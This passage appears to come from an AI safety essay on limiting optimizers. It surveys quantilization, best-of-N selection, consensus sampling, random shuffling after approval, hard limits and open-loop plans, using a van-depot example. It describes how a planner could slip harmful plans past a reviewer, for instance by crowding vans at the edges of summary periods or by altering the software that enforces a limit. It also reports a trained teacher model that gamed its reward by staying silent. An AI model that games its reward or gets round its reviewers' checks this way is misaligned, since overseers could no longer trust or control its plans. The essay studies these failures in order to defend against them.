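*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the true value of an action into the part the designer wrote into the score and a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and people's actions lose an average of k to it, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q on average. For example, if people's schedules have an average hidden loss of $10, a 0.01-quantilizer's schedules could lose an average of $1,000. The quantilizer is then guaranteed to do better than imitating people only if it raises the visible score by more than $990 on average.

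This guarantee weakens if the score can also leave out benefits. Suppose 1 in 100 ordinary schedules has a hidden benefit of $1 million, and another 1 in 100 has a hidden cost of $1 million. On average these cancel out. But if the harmful schedules have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer picks only those and loses $1 million every time. The limit on costs still holds, since the average hidden cost has grown exactly a hundredfold, but the quantilizer no longer gets the benefits that balanced it. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

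Carey also compared quantilizers with imitators and full optimizers in three simple games. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward, so the full optimizer made it lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers beat the optimizers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game with q set to 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only one of the three to which the guarantee applies. These quantilizers were only approximate, because they had learned to imitate the best human games from limited records.

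Quantilizing has become easy for language models. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) take a different route to a rule that amounts to quantilizing. The model writes N drafts, and a program ranks them and returns one at random from the top N/M. With N = 10,000 and M = 100, it picks from the best 100.

Best-of-n selection can make a flawed draft up to n times as likely, so generating more drafts can make the result worse. Under Sriraman and Block's rule, the factor stays close to M, a number someone has to choose, however many drafts there are. They measure quality by how often an answer beats an ordinary draft, and prove that extra drafts don't weaken their guarantee. The remaining risk is roughly M times the chance that the scoring program misjudges which of two ordinary drafts is better. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n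 to remain the usual method where protection against generating too many drafts isn't essential.

A cap on each plan's probability is also stricter than a limit on KL divergence, which can fail when losses are heavy-tailed. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) compares a KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence. Under the chi-squared penalty, the factor by which any answer becomes more likely is at most roughly the maximum reward divided by the penalty's strength. Under the KL penalty, that factor can be exponential in the same ratio. If the ratio is 10, an answer can become around 10 times more likely under the chi-squared penalty and up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely under the KL penalty.

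### Finding a distribution to trust

All of this assumes that somebody can supply a trusted distribution. In practice, developers would probably train a model to imitate people, and the imitation will be imperfect. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation must give some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take, because it can't rule them out. An optimizer can then select those actions.

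In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. Another language model rated the original teacher's conversations better than the 20-nat version's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat version's in 85%.

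A 10-nat limit should roughly rule out behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the silence probably came from the imitation's errors. They also prove that more training data barely helps an idealized learner, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The experiment and the proof concern KL limits, but a quantilizer has the same weakness. If the imitation gives a probability of one in 1,000 to something people never do, a 0.01-quantilizer might do it one time in ten.

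Cohen and colleagues would prefer an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the people being imitated. When the models' probabilities differ too much for the imitator to choose an action, it asks for help. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator.

A reviewer can also use several planners, trusting that some of them are safe without knowing which. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a program that picks one of k models at random and asks it for a draft. The program then looks up the probability that each model would have written that draft. It accepts the draft with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R drafts in a row, it stops without accepting one. The chance of a harmful result is at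 most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

Suppose two planners use the lottery and a third always schedules a jam. With s = 2 and R = 10, the chance of a jam is at most 7 in a billion, and the program returns no schedule about one time in 1,000. The method only requires the two honest planners to give every schedule the same probability, so it works even though they would almost never write the same schedule. If each always wrote its own favorite schedule, the program would reject everything.

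Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Across 30 prompts, the program never returned a picture with a hidden number. It returned no picture for 37% of the prompts when allowed one try, but returned one for every prompt when allowed four. The hidden numbers were unusually easy to catch because the source that hid them assigned its pictures a probability of 1. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, and that small risks add up over repeated use.

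### Ordinary steps and short messages

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they make a series of decisions. Suppose the depot uses a separate quantilizer for each van, with q = 0.2, and departures score higher if the van leaves just as a shuttle bus arrives. A bus arrives once every five minutes, so each quantilizer picks at random from the 200 minutes with a bus. No van is more than five times as likely to leave in any minute as it was under the lottery. But about 50 vans now leave in each minute with a bus, and the road jams nearly 190 times a day. If a single quantilizer with q = 0.2 chose the whole schedule, the probability of a jam would be at most 4 in a billion.

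In a more extreme example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute for a million minutes. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the record as a program. If people buy and sell equally often, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 can always pick whichever action it ranks higher, so it can write any program of that length using only ordinary trades.

The limit therefore has to cover the whole plan. Cohen and colleagues recommend the same for KL limits. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total limit, the teacher was silent for at least as large a share of the time, even though its average divergence per word fell. But a limit on the whole plan leaves very little selection for each part. A 0.01-quantilizer has only 6.6 bits of selection to spread across 10,000 vans.

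Another objection is that a quantilizer is a full optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, and that safety researchers have already found limits on output unsatisfactory. The argument works in both directions. An optimizer limited to n bits can send about 2ⁿ messages. If the trusted distribution gives each message a fair share of its probability, the best message has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as the optimizer. Conversely, the optimizer can choose from a numbered list of plans drawn at random from the trusted distribution. If the list contains a few times 2ⁿ plans, at least one is almost certainly in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, and the optimizer needs only about n bits to send its number.

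An optimizer with few bits of output and a quantilizer can be equally good at raising a score, but they may not be equally dangerous. If a button releases a large payment, an optimizer with one bit of output can press it whenever that raises its score. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can press it at most twice as often as the trusted people do, even though the command is just as short. The two are equivalent only if the trusted distribution already makes short commands likely. Kalai and colleagues do count a small number of bits as a protection. In their program, an untrusted model can influence the output by at most log₂(R + 1) bits, where R is the number of tries, or about 2.3 bits for four tries. However, the model can use those bits only to choose among drafts from the safe models or to make the program give up.

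LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Sriraman and Block's rule makes the quantilizer practical for choosing among drafts, but the depot still needs drafts it can trust.

### Shuffling the details after approval

The depot could also let the planner write any schedule, then shift the departure times after the reviewer approves it. For each van, a clerk draws a random whole number from −15 to 15 and moves the departure by that many minutes. The 40 vans planned for 10:17 then spread over 31 minutes, and on average only about 1.3 of them still leave at 10:17. If the planner moved the extra vans there from the surrounding quarter-hours, about nine other vans land on 10:17 by chance. The average number leaving at 10:17 is then back to ten, and the chance of 40 vans leaving in that minute is less than one in a trillion.

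The planner has to schedule 40 × 31 = 1,240 vans between 10:02 and 10:32 to bring the average number of vans at 10:17 back up to 40. The reviewer's sheet then shows at least 1,240 departures for that hour instead of about 600. If a jam at any minute would serve the planner's goal, scheduling 930 vans gives it about a three in four chance of causing one, but that total would also stand out.

The planner can do better by again scheduling 600 vans for 10:59 and 600 for 11:00, so that both hourly totals look normal. The shifts spread these 1,200 vans over half an hour at almost 39 a minute, so a jam is practically certain. The reviewer can prevent this by asking for half-hourly totals. The planner can then crowd only 600 vans around a boundary, which the shifts spread out to about 19 a minute, and each such crowd has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a jam.

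Random shifts flatten any pattern much narrower than the range of the shifts. Tampering has to be at least about that wide to survive them, so a reviewer can see it if each period in the summary is no longer than that range.

The clerk has to draw the shifts after the planner has finished, using random numbers the planner can't predict or influence. Assigning a bank's loans to securities by lot requires the same precaution. Later steps in the process also must not undo the shifts. For example, a dispatcher who holds vans at the gate until 40 are waiting can still jam the road.

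Shuffling also destroys useful fine-tuning. If drivers don't learn their shifts in advance, they have to arrive 15 minutes early and wait 15 minutes on average. That adds up to 2,500 paid hours a day, compared with 333 when the vans leave at ten a minute. The depot can avoid much of this waiting by announcing the shifts the day before, but it still can't time departures to meet a bus or a customer's delivery slot. In other plans, nearly every random change does damage. For example, shuffling the characters of a computer program would break it even if nobody had tampered with it.

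### Limits that hold for every microstate

The depot could install a gate that lets at most 39 vans through per minute. No schedule can then jam the road, so the reviewer no longer needs to know whether the schedule is typical. Premise 1 concerns predictions that hold for nearly all microstates, so the argument does not apply to predictions that hold for all of them.

Conservation laws provide limits of this kind. No pattern of delays could send more light through Vellekoop's white paint than the laser supplied. Budgets can also provide them. If an account holds $10,000 and the bank allows no overdraft, no combination of payments lets a planner spend more than that. The form of a contract can set a limit too. For example, an ordinary senior tranche limits how much a buyer can lose to packed lemons.

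A value-at-risk cap limits only the probability of a large loss. Suppose the supervisor instead requires the trader to keep at least $90 of the original $100 in every state of the market. Contracts that pay $90 in the bad state and in the disaster cost $38.70, leaving enough for about $108 in ordinary times. Compared with the value-at-risk cap, the trader makes about $6 less in ordinary times, but the loss in a disaster falls from $84 to $10.

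The gate is also cheap. If 40 vans are planned for 10:17, one waits a minute. Even if the planner sends out whole busloads to save wages, the gate adds only about 37 paid hours a day. Without a gate, though, a limit that holds for every microstate can be very expensive. To carry any possible schedule, the road would need room for 10,000 vans in one minute, 250 times the number that jams it now. Engineers rely on averages because building for the worst arrangement usually costs too much.

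Somebody also has to know which quantity to limit. The gate protects the access road but not a bridge farther along, where vans that left at different times might meet. And the limit has to cover the total, because a planner can get around a $1,000 limit on each payment by making many payments. If the planner can change the software that enforces the limit, the limit no longer holds for every plan.

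### Fixing the plan in advance

Finally, the reviewer can keep the plan open-loop by forbidding measurements and changes during execution. By Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, this removes the part of a planner's control that comes from information gathered along the way. It works best where noise or chaos erases the influence of a planner that can't measure. For example, the controller of the logistic map lost control within about 20 steps once it stopped measuring.

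At the depot, this rules out the dispatcher who counts vans at the gate, a case the random shifts don't cover. It doesn't prevent the original jam at 10:17, because the planner wrote that into the schedule and needed no measurements. It also doesn't help if the planner learned a password beforehand.

Banning feedback can make a plan much less competent. If a van breaks down and blocks the access road for 20 minutes, a fixed schedule sends about 200 more vans toward it. A drug trial that nobody can change has to continue after patients fall ill. Drexler's open agency depends on monitoring and revision for safety, so a ban on feedback would remove one of its main protections.

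One compromise is to let the plan respond to measurements only through rules that the reviewer has read. This works for a few rules, but a plan that depends on k yes-or-no measurements can unfold in up to 2ᵏ ways, which is 8 for three measurements and more than a million for 20. The reviewer could instead require new approval for each revision, but this delays corrections, which matters most in chaotic systems. If errors double every day and approval takes a week, an error is 128 times as large by the time anyone may correct it.

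The reviewer might also limit the operators to stopping the plan. This preserves much of the safety benefit of feedback, but a temporary stop can cause harm. If a dispatcher halts the vans for four minutes and then releases them, about 40 will leave at once. Operators who are allowed to restart the vans therefore need the gate as well, so that a queue can't leave faster than 39 a minute.
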